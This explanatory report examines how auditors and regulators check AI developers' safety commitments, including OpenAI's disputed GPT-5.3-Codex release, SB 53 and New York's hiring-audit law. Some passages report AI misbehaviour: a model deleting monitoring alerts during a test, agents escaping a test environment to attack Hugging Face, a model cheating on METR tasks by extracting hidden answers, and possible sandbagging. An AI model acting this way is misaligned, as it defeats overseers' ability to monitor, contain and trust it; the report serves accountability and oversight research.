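# Verifying compliance with AI safety commitments before the standards are defined

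## What does it mean to check a commitment whose standard is not defined?

A safety commitment is an AI developer's promise to do or refrain from something to limit the risks of its AI systems. Developers have promised to test new models for dangerous abilities before release, to protect trained models against theft, and to hold back any model whose risks they cannot contain. Some of these promises are voluntary, and some now carry legal force. Anyone who wants to check them needs a standard, an agreed statement of what counts as adequate conduct. Many of the promises have no such standard yet, but outside reviewers (auditors, evaluators, regulators and watchdogs) have begun checking them anyway.

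### Where the commitments come from

Most commitments appear in a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic, which builds the Claude models, published the first example that September and called it the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that in this first version, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level.

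Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, agreeing to publish their own safety frameworks. Four more joined later. In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The count was still twelve in March 2026, when Stelling, Murray and colleagues revised *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). METR's index of the documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, listed six other signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, as having published none.

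METR found that all twelve frameworks describe some form of accountability and some procedure for updating the policy, but only nine set capability thresholds and only eight state conditions for halting development.

Legislators then built on these documents. California's SB 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for measurable risk tiers from its signatories. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices align with both. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an advocacy group's scorecard, reported that five leading developers had fuller frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

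### Three different checks

"Did the company keep its word?" can mean three things, and a reviewer who does one of them has not done the others.

The simplest check is whether a factual claim is true. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks. A reviewer with access to the company's computing logs could verify this without judging whether two weeks was long enough.

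A compliance review checks whether the developer did what it committed to do. Anthropic carried out one internally in 2024 and describes it on its policy's update page (Anthropic, 2026). The policy called for model evaluations every three months, and Anthropic found that the latest round had finished three days late. It also found that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk.

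An adequacy review assesses whether the commitment, if kept, would limit the risk enough. Here, it would assess whether testing every three months is frequent enough to catch a dangerous ability before somebody misuses it. After its own lapse, Anthropic extended the interval to six months on the ground that rushed tests are worse, which may well be true. But a developer that tests every five months breaks the old rule and satisfies the new one, so a compliance review would record an improvement even though the developer's models are exactly as dangerous as before.

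Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, make the same distinction between compliance and adequacy and address only compliance. A developer can pass a compliance review and still fall short on adequacy, as the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) illustrates. The policy separates the company's own plans from a more demanding list of what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following the second list unilaterally, because a developer that paused alone would let competitors with weaker protections set the pace. By its own account, then, Anthropic could keep every commitment it has made as a company and the risk might still be too high.

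The policy calls for a third-party review about once a year, which will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A separate external review of Anthropic's Risk Reports addresses adequacy. In these periodic reports, the company argues that its models' benefits justify their risks. Anthropic calls the external reviews an experiment and commits to one only when a heavily redacted report covers a model able to automate AI research, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, asks for one.

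Published work does not always separate verifying a developer's claims from evaluating its practices against relevant standards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), for example, defines an audit as including both. A reader who sees the word "audited" therefore still has to find out which task the auditor performed.

### Five ways a standard can be undefined

Checking a factual claim requires little more than evidence, but a compliance review also needs criteria, the specific tests a reviewer uses to decide whether the developer met its commitment. Specialists use the term "operationalisation" for turning a broad promise into usable criteria. The wording of current frameworks makes this harder in at least five ways.

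The most familiar obstacle is vague wording. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level must have "appropriate security controls" during development, and before release it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. (A control is a policy, process or technical measure meant to change a risk, and a reviewer can test whether it is present and working.) OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it gives no figure for how unlikely such an event must become before the risk counts as sufficiently minimised. An internal group of OpenAI leaders makes that assessment, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI's account of its newer procedures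 from November, describes an added safety review at each stage of development, but the test is still whether the protections are "sufficient".

Sometimes a developer leaves a threshold undefined and promises to define it later. In April 2025, OpenAI said that for a model at the Critical level, it would halt development "until we have specified safeguards and security controls" that would meet a Critical standard. It had no such model then. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, announced that the company's Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Two weeks earlier, Axios reported, OpenAI had been rewriting its framework because its models were approaching or reaching those thresholds, and had paused some of the work on Astra until it could meet a tougher security standard. A reviewer checking the halt clause that week would first have had to establish whether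 OpenAI had yet "specified" anything, and only OpenAI could say what would count.

A commitment is harder to check when it concerns a property that no accepted test can measure. OpenAI keeps a list of capabilities under study, some of which need more research "before they can be rigorously measured". Anthropic acknowledges that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a risk threshold. When it concluded in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, it acknowledged that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Where tests do exist, they usually measure a proxy, which stands in for the property that matters. OpenAI describes its automated evaluations as proxies. It also lists the possibility that a model will deliberately underperform when tested,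 which would make the proxy unreliable too.

Readers can also dispute the scope of a clause. OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model causing harm of its own accord, before it uses a model with High cybersecurity capability widely inside the company. The description of the risk next to that requirement contains the phrase "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", which refers to a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. Readers could conclude that every model at the High level needs the safeguards, or that only models that also have this autonomy do. On the narrower reading, the requirement depends on a capability that OpenAI lists among those still under study.

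Finally, the developer may rewrite the commitment, and a reviewer cannot hold it to text that it has removed. Anthropic calls its policy a "living document", and METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026. The company makes these changes openly, with board approval and a log of each one. A revision of May 2025 excluded more kinds of insider from the scope of a security standard, and the rewrite of February 2026 dropped the promise to reduce the risk from Anthropic's own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protections, provided that it says so publicly and stays more protective than the rival. None of this implies bad faith, and a policy frozen in 2023 would probably be worse.

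### What better drafting can cure

Disputed scope is the easiest of these to fix, since somebody only has to choose a reading and write it down. Anthropic did so within six weeks in 2026. Its February text described AI compressing two years of progress into one, and readers pointed out that "progress" could mean either AI capabilities or researchers' productivity. The April version specified capabilities. A footnote in the current text works through the arithmetic. If a developer's effective computing scale grows ninefold in a normal year (three times the hardware, three times the efficiency), doubling the rate of progress means it grows about 81-fold in a year.

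The same clause also shows the limits of better drafting. To apply it, a reviewer must estimate how fast AI would have advanced without significant help from AI, and then judge whether automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the difference between that rate and the actual one. Rewording the clause would not provide that estimate. All the properties that lack an accepted test have this problem, and only research will help.

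Only some vague terms can currently be replaced with a standard that someone could check. A drafter could replace "appropriate security controls" with a list or a reference to an outside scale. Anthropic already refers to a scale from RAND, a research institute, when it describes the security that more capable models would need. "Sufficiently minimize" is harder to replace. A company could write that the annual chance of severe harm must stay below one in a million, but that might be worse than the vague wording, because it would look precise even though nobody can currently tell whether a given model meets it.

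When a commitment leaves a threshold blank, it can at least set a deadline for filling it in and state what happens until then. OpenAI's halt clause states what happens until then, and it puts the burden of not knowing on the developer, which seems right. Filling in the blank takes more than drafting, because someone has to discover which safeguards would hold against a model at that level.

The remedy for developers rewriting their commitments is procedural. A reviewer can specify the version and date under review, and a developer can promise to give notice before it weakens a clause. But the developer also controls the document containing that promise, which is one reason to back it with a law or contract.

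### Who checks, and what they can see

Homewood and colleagues list who could carry out a commissioned review: the large accounting firms, specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, security auditors, law firms, consultancies and firms that audit AI products, alone or in combination. Regulators check compliance under legal powers, and watchdogs such as the Future of Life Institute publish assessments that no developer commissioned. These reviewers' skills hardly overlap. For example, an accountant can establish that a procedure ran on the date claimed, but it takes an evaluator to judge whether the test inside the procedure measured anything.

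"Audit" usually implies a more formal process than "review", and more assurance, which is how much confidence the reviewer's conclusion gives readers. A reviewer without enough evidence to reach a conclusion can issue a disclaimer of opinion, a formal statement that it reached none.

Anyone checking a commitment knows less than the developer does. Even inside the company, according to Homewood and colleagues, directors and most employees cannot see how their colleagues apply the framework. Outsiders can see even less. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (Future of Life Institute, 2025), a survey of who had honoured the Seoul commitments, relied on a company's own survey answers to describe its framework as substantially implemented, and described the extent of implementation at other companies as unclear. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments use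 public information, which rarely shows the exact conditions of a test or whether the company softened a bad result. Developers that give reviewers access can substantially influence the timing and scope of the review and what the reviewer may publish.

Developers have some reason to be cautious. Homewood and colleagues cite the case of an Amazon Web Services insider who noticed a weakness during a security compliance review and later used it to access sensitive banking data at Capital One.

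A vague commitment is harder for an outsider to check than a precise one, because the outsider must find out how the developer interpreted it as well as what the developer did. That interpretation is usually found in internal memos and meetings. At Anthropic, the official who implements the policy is also responsible for "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". At OpenAI, the internal advisory group decides whether the framework covers a model in ambiguous cases. So the developer under review often supplies both the criterion and the evidence.

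## How can the same release be judged both compliant and non-compliant?

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs software. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, accused OpenAI of leaving out safeguards that its own safety framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework did not require them for this model. Both sides were reading the same documents, and OpenAI had written the framework and supplied most of the evidence. They largely agreed on what OpenAI had done, but disagreed about what one clause meant and whether the model had an ability that nobody knew how to measure.

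### What SB 53 requires

The accusation was more serious than it would have been a few months earlier, because California's SB 53 had taken effect on 1 January. The law's heaviest duties fall on large developers. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes these as companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million the previous year.

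California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what it does when a model crosses one, and how it handles the risks of using its own models internally, but the law largely leaves the content to the developer. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and of the other steps it took to follow the framework. It can do this in a system card, the technical report that usually accompanies a release. It may rewrite the framework if it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

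A developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, but the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A California State Assembly analysis lists this exemption among the amendments to the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The exemption covers only statements, and nothing in the section excuses a developer that broke its framework through an honest misreading. An ambiguous clause might therefore protect OpenAI from a charge of misleading the public but not from a charge of non-compliance.

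The state's Attorney General enforces these duties. As National Law Review notes, private parties cannot sue over noncompliance, so the Midas Project could complain but could not sue OpenAI under the Act.

### What the clause means

The dispute was over the scope of a clause in OpenAI's framework that requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for models with High cybersecurity capability. The framework mentions long-range autonomy only in the neighbouring column, which describes the risk. OpenAI worries that a model able to get past the company's sandboxes (sealed test environments) or monitoring could leave it unable to track any other danger.

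In a note towards the end of its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. It had meant the safeguards to apply only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked.

The Midas Project held that the High rating was enough by itself. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) also reports the group's fallback argument that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The AI commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion, according to the Midas Project's own account, *AI companies are testing the limits of their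 own safety commitments* (Gallagher).

OpenAI's best textual argument, which its critics tend to pass over, is that its framework ties safeguards to specific risks. The requirement appears in a column headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", and elsewhere the framework describes choosing safeguards by first identifying the plausible ways a harm could happen. If only an autonomous model can cause the harm, the safeguard has nothing to prevent in a model without autonomy. This is a sensible way to run a risk policy, and it explains why someone at OpenAI might have thought the autonomy condition too obvious to repeat.

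Other parts of the document favour the Midas Project's reading. In the entry for long-range autonomy, OpenAI calls for a "misalignment" safeguards report if a model has High or Critical capabilities in any tracked category. (The heading there is "Potential response", and a reader could take the entry to assume that the model is already autonomous.) OpenAI also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims that could show a misaligned model to be safe enough. This suggests OpenAI would write the report and argue in it that the model could not act alone. On OpenAI's later reading, the same belief means no report is needed. On the wording alone, the Midas Project seems to have the better case, but OpenAI's reading doesn't look dishonest.

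The choice of reading matters because OpenAI disclosed that it was monitoring its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal use. If the clause covers every model rated High, OpenAI probably broke it, based on what it disclosed.

### Whether the model was autonomous

Even under OpenAI's reading, the dispute would have continued, because its definition of long-range autonomy is imprecise. The definition requires a sequence of actions long enough to realise a High-level threat, such as a cyberattack, but specifies no number of hours or steps and no success rate. OpenAI said that it had no robust test or threshold for this ability and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had shown no long-range autonomy on the proxy tests, and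 that internal experts had confirmed this, including the Safety Advisory Group, the company leaders who oversee the framework.

Some of the evidence in the system card supports them. Irregular, a security company, tested the model on scenarios that require planning and carrying out a multi-stage cyber operation under realistic constraints, and the model solved none. It also failed three of the fifteen attack scenarios that OpenAI ran on simulated networks, including one that tested whether it could evade detection software.

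But the model passed the other twelve scenarios, while its predecessor had passed eight, and OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation observed the model making progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. In early attempts at the detection scenario, the model found a key in a log file, used it to enter the monitoring system and deleted the alerts its intrusion had triggered. The exercise called for evading defences, and OpenAI closed the loophole before recording the model's failure. Even so, tampering with monitoring is close to the danger described next to the disputed clause. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks of autonomous task completion.

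OpenAI also handled uncertainty about cybersecurity differently from uncertainty about autonomy. It had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex reached the High level in cybersecurity, but it treated the model as High because it could not rule this out. It could not measure autonomy robustly either, but it concluded from the absence of evidence and its experts' opinion that the model lacked this ability. If it had instead assumed that the model had the ability because it could not rule it out, it would have needed the safeguards even on its own reading of the clause. OpenAI could answer that its proxies and experts gave it positive reasons to believe the model lacked autonomy, but it has not published enough about either for an outsider to judge.

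OpenAI's later experience gives some reason to doubt the February judgement. In July 2026 the company reported that another internal model, designed to work alone for very long periods, had behaved in unwanted ways that existing deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and wrote new evaluations. Because this was a different model, the incident cannot show that the February judgement was wrong, but it does show that OpenAI's tests could miss problems that appear over long runs.

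### What an outsider could establish

A careful reader of the public documents, with no special access, could have answered about half of the relevant questions in February.

| Question | Answer from public documents |
|---|---|
| Did OpenAI have a published framework? | Yes, the version of April 2025 |
| Did it treat the model as High in cybersecurity? | Yes, as a precaution |
| Did it publish a system card with the release? | Yes, on the same day |
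| Was its internal monitoring adequate for a misalignment safeguards report? | No, by OpenAI's own account |
| Did it have a robust test of long-range autonomy? | No, by OpenAI's own account |
| Does the clause cover every model rated High? | Open: the text gives some support to both readings |
| Could the model carry out a long attack without direction? | Open: the evidence conflicts and no accepted test exists |
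| Why did OpenAI's experts conclude that it lacked autonomy? | Unknown: OpenAI published their conclusion but not their reasoning |
| How widely had staff used the model before its release? | Unknown: OpenAI gave no figures |
| What did the drafters of the clause intend in 2025? | Unknown, apart from OpenAI's explanation in 2026 |

If the clause covers every model rated High, the known facts point to non-compliance. If it covers only autonomous models, the verdict depends on whether the model is autonomous, and there is no accepted test for that. Access to OpenAI's internal records would help clarify the experts' reasoning, the extent of internal use and the drafters' intentions, but it would not provide such a test.

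Much of the case against OpenAI came from its own admissions. A developer that had published a vaguer system card would have been harder to accuse, so a law that relies on disclosure gives developers a reason to disclose less. Gallagher also points out that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model ships.

### What California and OpenAI have done since

OpenAI has maintained that it complied. It promised clearer wording in a future version of the framework, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing another version. The Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. As of mid-November, the office appears to have announced no finding on GPT-5.3-Codex.

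California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November over a different matter. In July, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. Bonta opened a formal investigation in September, then subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving its models (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

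The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a public-nuisance statute, but not SB 53. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the state wants OpenAI to install monitoring and secure its test environments, and seeks $2,500 per violation. Attorney General Bonta also wants the company to give up profits from the practices he calls risky, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has yet tested the allegations.

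In a nuisance and unfair competition case, the state may not have to prove what OpenAI's framework meant, because it can argue that OpenAI endangered the public whatever the framework required. The court may therefore never decide whether the February release complied with the framework, although the alleged harm resembles what the disputed clause was meant to prevent, which was models inside the company getting past its controls. The models involved in the July attack were newer and more capable than GPT-5.3-Codex, so the attack is not evidence that it could have done the same.

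The state has also struggled to obtain information. In its complaint, the state says OpenAI answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and some redacted communications (quoted via the news site CyberScoop in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If the state's account is right, even a reviewer with subpoena powers may at first see little more than the public does.

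### A clear clause with an unsettled scoring rule

OpenAI could have avoided part of the February dispute by defining autonomy numerically. One candidate measure is METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task that an AI model would complete half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a person, not how long the model runs. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR estimates the time horizon by recording how consistently the model finishes each of more than a hundred coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. METR put an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 2 hours 42 minutes, and the website Aigazine reported a later METR estimate of about 6.5 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex.

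In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR's estimate depended heavily on how it scored cheating attempts.

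Suppose a developer promised extra safeguards for any model with a 50% time horizon of at least 24 hours. Everyone agrees on what the clause means and accepts the same record of what the model did.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Safeguards required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
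| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes |

A reviewer could defend any of these rules, at least for some purposes. Counting cheating as failure makes sense because the model did not do the assigned task, but it may understate the ability of a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success gives credit for finding an exploit, which is a real and worrying skill but not the one the test is meant to measure. Discarding the attempts avoids scoring them either way, but it left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which is partly why the interval is so wide.

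The verdict also depends on the threshold. With a 10-hour threshold, all three estimates would have triggered the safeguards, so the choice of scoring rule would not have mattered. A 24-hour threshold lies inside both intervals that METR published, so even a reviewer who had settled on one of the two corresponding scoring rules could not be confident of the verdict.

The developer could remove the dispute by naming METR's standard method in the commitment. The measured figure would then be 11.3 hours, and the developer would not have to add safeguards. But METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI had the right to review and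 approve METR's post, though METR says it did not change any of its conclusions as a result.

The standard method counts each detected cheating attempt as a failure, so a model that cheats on tasks it could have solved honestly gets a shorter time horizon. If a developer built a commitment on this method, such cheating would make the model less likely to trigger the safeguards.

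## What can a reviewer without AI expertise establish?

A reviewer without AI expertise could compare dates to confirm that OpenAI published the GPT-5.3-Codex system card on the day it released the model. But even OpenAI had no robust test of whether the model could act alone for long periods. Most reviews of a safety commitment involve both simple factual checks and technical questions about the model, and the reviewer may be an accounting firm, a law firm or a public agency with almost no staff who understand AI models.

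### Seven questions in order of difficulty

Suppose a developer promises to test each new model for its ability to help build biological weapons, and to have a named executive approve a report on the results before release. A reviewer could check this promise with seven questions, each tending to need more AI expertise than the one before.

| Question | What the reviewer would examine | Can a generalist answer it? |
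|---|---|---|
| Does the report exist? | The document itself | Yes |
| Did the developer finish it before release? | Version history and release date | Yes |
| Did the named executive approve it? | Approval emails, minutes, an interview | Yes |
| Did the developer run the test? | Logs, and the staff who ran it | Mostly |
| Does the report match the results? | Raw results and scoring rules | Partly |
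| Was it the right test? | The design of the test | No |
| Does the result show that the risk is acceptable? | The whole argument from evidence to decision | No, and a technical expert cannot settle it alone either |

The first three questions are ordinary audit work, and the main obstacle is getting the records. A generalist can check whether the developer ran the test by looking for a log and asking the engineer what happened. The reviewer may need help telling a complete run from an abandoned one, or confirming that the developer released the same model it tested.

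A reviewer without AI expertise can easily check that the figure in a report matches the one in the results file, but the file itself may be wrong. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a guide from an industry body for AI developers, notes that rerunning a test often reveals subtle problems, such as a mistake in the developer's set-up or a model that is surprisingly sensitive to small changes in the prompt. The reviewer cannot rerun tests but can help choose which ones a specialist should rerun. According to the Forum, assessors usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. A reviewer can notice a score just below a threshold without AI expertise.

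A generalist cannot judge whether a test was the right one. A model that scores well on questions about pathogens might be able to help someone make a weapon, or it might just know a lot of microbiology. Exercises in which a model searches for hidden strings in insecure software might measure skill at attacking real systems or skill at puzzles. The Frontier Model Forum holds that judging such tests takes deep expertise in both evaluation science and the specific risk. The Forum seems to be right, although developers have an obvious interest in limiting who may criticise their tests. A bad test can come with a design document, a score and a signature just as a good one can, so a generalist cannot use the paperwork to tell them apart.

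The last question is partly about reasoning and partly about values. A careful lawyer can spot a conclusion that goes further than the data, or an unstated assumption, but needs a biologist to say whether the assumption is plausible. The biologist can estimate how much a model would help an attacker, but has no special authority to decide how much danger the public should accept.

A reviewer without AI expertise can find a breach more easily than judge its importance. Any outside auditor with the records could have noticed that Anthropic's 2024 evaluations finished late, but only someone who understood the tests could judge how much the delay mattered.

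### How six kinds of reviewer compare

Homewood and colleagues rated six kinds of firm on five criteria. The ratings are their own judgements, not measurements, and their affiliations include METR, one of the evaluation firms they discuss.

| Kind of firm | AI expertise | Risk management | Compliance reviews | Public reputation | Handling sensitive information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accounting firms | Low | High | High | High | High |
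| AI evaluation firms | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Consulting firms | Low | High | Low | Medium | High |
| AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Security audit firms | Low | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |

The Big Four (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) rate high on everything except AI expertise. Only evaluation firms rate high on that, but they rate low on compliance reviews because, as of 2025, they had never carried one out.

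Some of the ratings are debatable. The Big Four earned their reputation mainly in other fields, so their audits of online platforms under EU law may be a better guide to how they would perform. Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that audit quality may depend on the partner in charge, and that partners with AI governance experience may not exist yet. Law firms rate medium on compliance reviews, even though Homewood and colleagues say most leading practices have minimal experience of comprehensive ones. Law firms are strong at interviewing staff and gathering evidence, and they can offer a developer attorney-client privilege, which can keep findings confidential. Confidentiality might make employees more candid, but could also help the developer withhold a bad result from the public.

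AI audit firms such as BABL AI and Holistic AI look like a sensible compromise, with a medium rating on four of the five criteria. However, they usually work for companies that use AI systems rather than those that build the most advanced models, and they have limited experience protecting very sensitive information.

Brundage and colleagues say an auditor needs, at a minimum, deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance. None of these firms seems to meet that standard alone.

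### What four kinds of evidence can reveal

A reviewer's findings also depend on what the developer lets them see. Homewood and colleagues sort evidence into four tiers, each generally more revealing and more sensitive than the last.

Structural evidence includes organisation charts, board minutes, public documents and signed statements from management. It lets a reviewer establish who is responsible for what and how the company intends to govern itself. It is easy to provide and exposes few secrets, but a reviewer who sees nothing else cannot tell whether staff follow the plan.

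Procedural evidence covers the records staff create as they carry out the policy, such as internal reports, approval emails and request tickets. A reviewer can use these to confirm that a process exists and to trace a particular decision through it. The records won't show unwritten habits, and staff who know an outsider will read their messages may censor themselves or move the conversation elsewhere.

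A reviewer can gather operational evidence by interviewing staff, sitting in on meetings or following one task from start to finish. This can reveal that a control works differently in practice from its written description, but it takes up a lot of employees' time.

Technical evidence comes from the model and the systems around it, and includes evaluation results, monitoring tools, system logs and the reviewer's own tests. A reviewer can use it to check a safety claim against the system itself instead of the company's description. Homewood and colleagues expect it to support the most confident findings, but it also carries the greatest risk of theft or misuse, and many of the tests need skills and computing power that auditors may lack.

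A generalist can make good use of the first three tiers. Technical evidence is harder to use. Anyone can try a publicly available model, but a reviewer who does not know what to test will learn little from it.

For a developer that wants only a minimal review, Homewood and colleagues suggest hiring a Big Four firm and showing it only structural evidence. The firm might settle the first two or three questions in the list above, but it would mostly have to take management's word on whether the developer ran the test. The developer would then publicly acknowledge that a review had taken place, and readers could easily assume that the firm had checked much more than it had.

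### A generalist enforcer in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 gives some evidence of how a generalist regulator performs. It regulates software that employers use to screen job candidates or assess staff for promotion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that employers must commission an independent bias audit each year, publish a summary and tell candidates about the software.

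The audit reports an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group. The ratio is the group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Compliance with the law is much easier to check than compliance with a promise to "sufficiently minimize" a catastrophic risk, because the city has already specified what the auditor must calculate.

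The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law, reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits and found one instance of non-compliance. The New York State Comptroller's auditors then reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. In their December 2025 report, which covered the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025, the auditors called its enforcement ineffective.

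A lack of technical skill explains part of the gap. According to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), the agency acknowledged that its technical capability was limited. It had arranged for the city's Office of Technology and Innovation to help, but did not consistently ask it to. DLA Piper reports that the agency did not use its own formal "Enforcement Workbook" either.

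The Comptroller's auditors were probably not AI specialists, since they work for a public audit office that checks how government agencies perform and spend money. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt report that the potential violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. An auditor can check posting and independence without knowing anything about machine learning, so some of the gap probably came from careless reviewing, which a workbook could have helped prevent.

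The auditors also used simple methods, such as phoning the city's 311 hotline with test complaints about hiring tools. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the agency, and an operator told one caller to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law.

The 17 violations are only potential, and one company could account for several, so they do not show that half of the companies broke the law. The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. Timko and Schmidt report that it agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full, including consulting the technology office, but declined to investigate all the potential violations, and it remains unclear how many of them were real.

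Both reviews also covered only companies that had published an audit. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. Only nineteen audits linked to the law appeared in its first six months. An employer that wrongly decided it was exempt would not have been in either sample.

Better enforcement alone would not ensure that audits are done well or that employers act on them. The city's rules let the bias auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). An enforcer would need some of the auditor's expertise to judge these choices. Employers do not have to act on the outcome, as National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes. An employer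 could therefore publish a very poor impact ratio, keep using the tool and still comply with Local Law 144, though it might face a discrimination claim under other laws.

The agency has since gained more technical staff. In September 2026 it announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026). It is too early to tell how much they will work on hiring tools.

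### Borrowing expertise

A reviewer that cannot hire 36 specialists can borrow some. The New York agency, for example, could have borrowed them from the technology office. Homewood and colleagues describe three ways to build a joint review team. The developer can hire several firms separately, hire a consortium, or hire one main firm that subcontracts to others. Accounting firms already bring in outside experts for specialised audits, and could bring in an evaluation firm to judge a developer's tests.

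A reviewer can also put the same question to several experts separately. It might ask three biologists whether a test of pathogen knowledge is evidence of a model's ability to help build a weapon. In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators proposed something similar for testing. They suggested in a letter that developers give several evaluation groups the same access as in-house safety staff, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. One team is unlikely to have all the necessary skills. Guidelines by Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and his colleagues call for experts in fields as different as cybersecurity and mental health.

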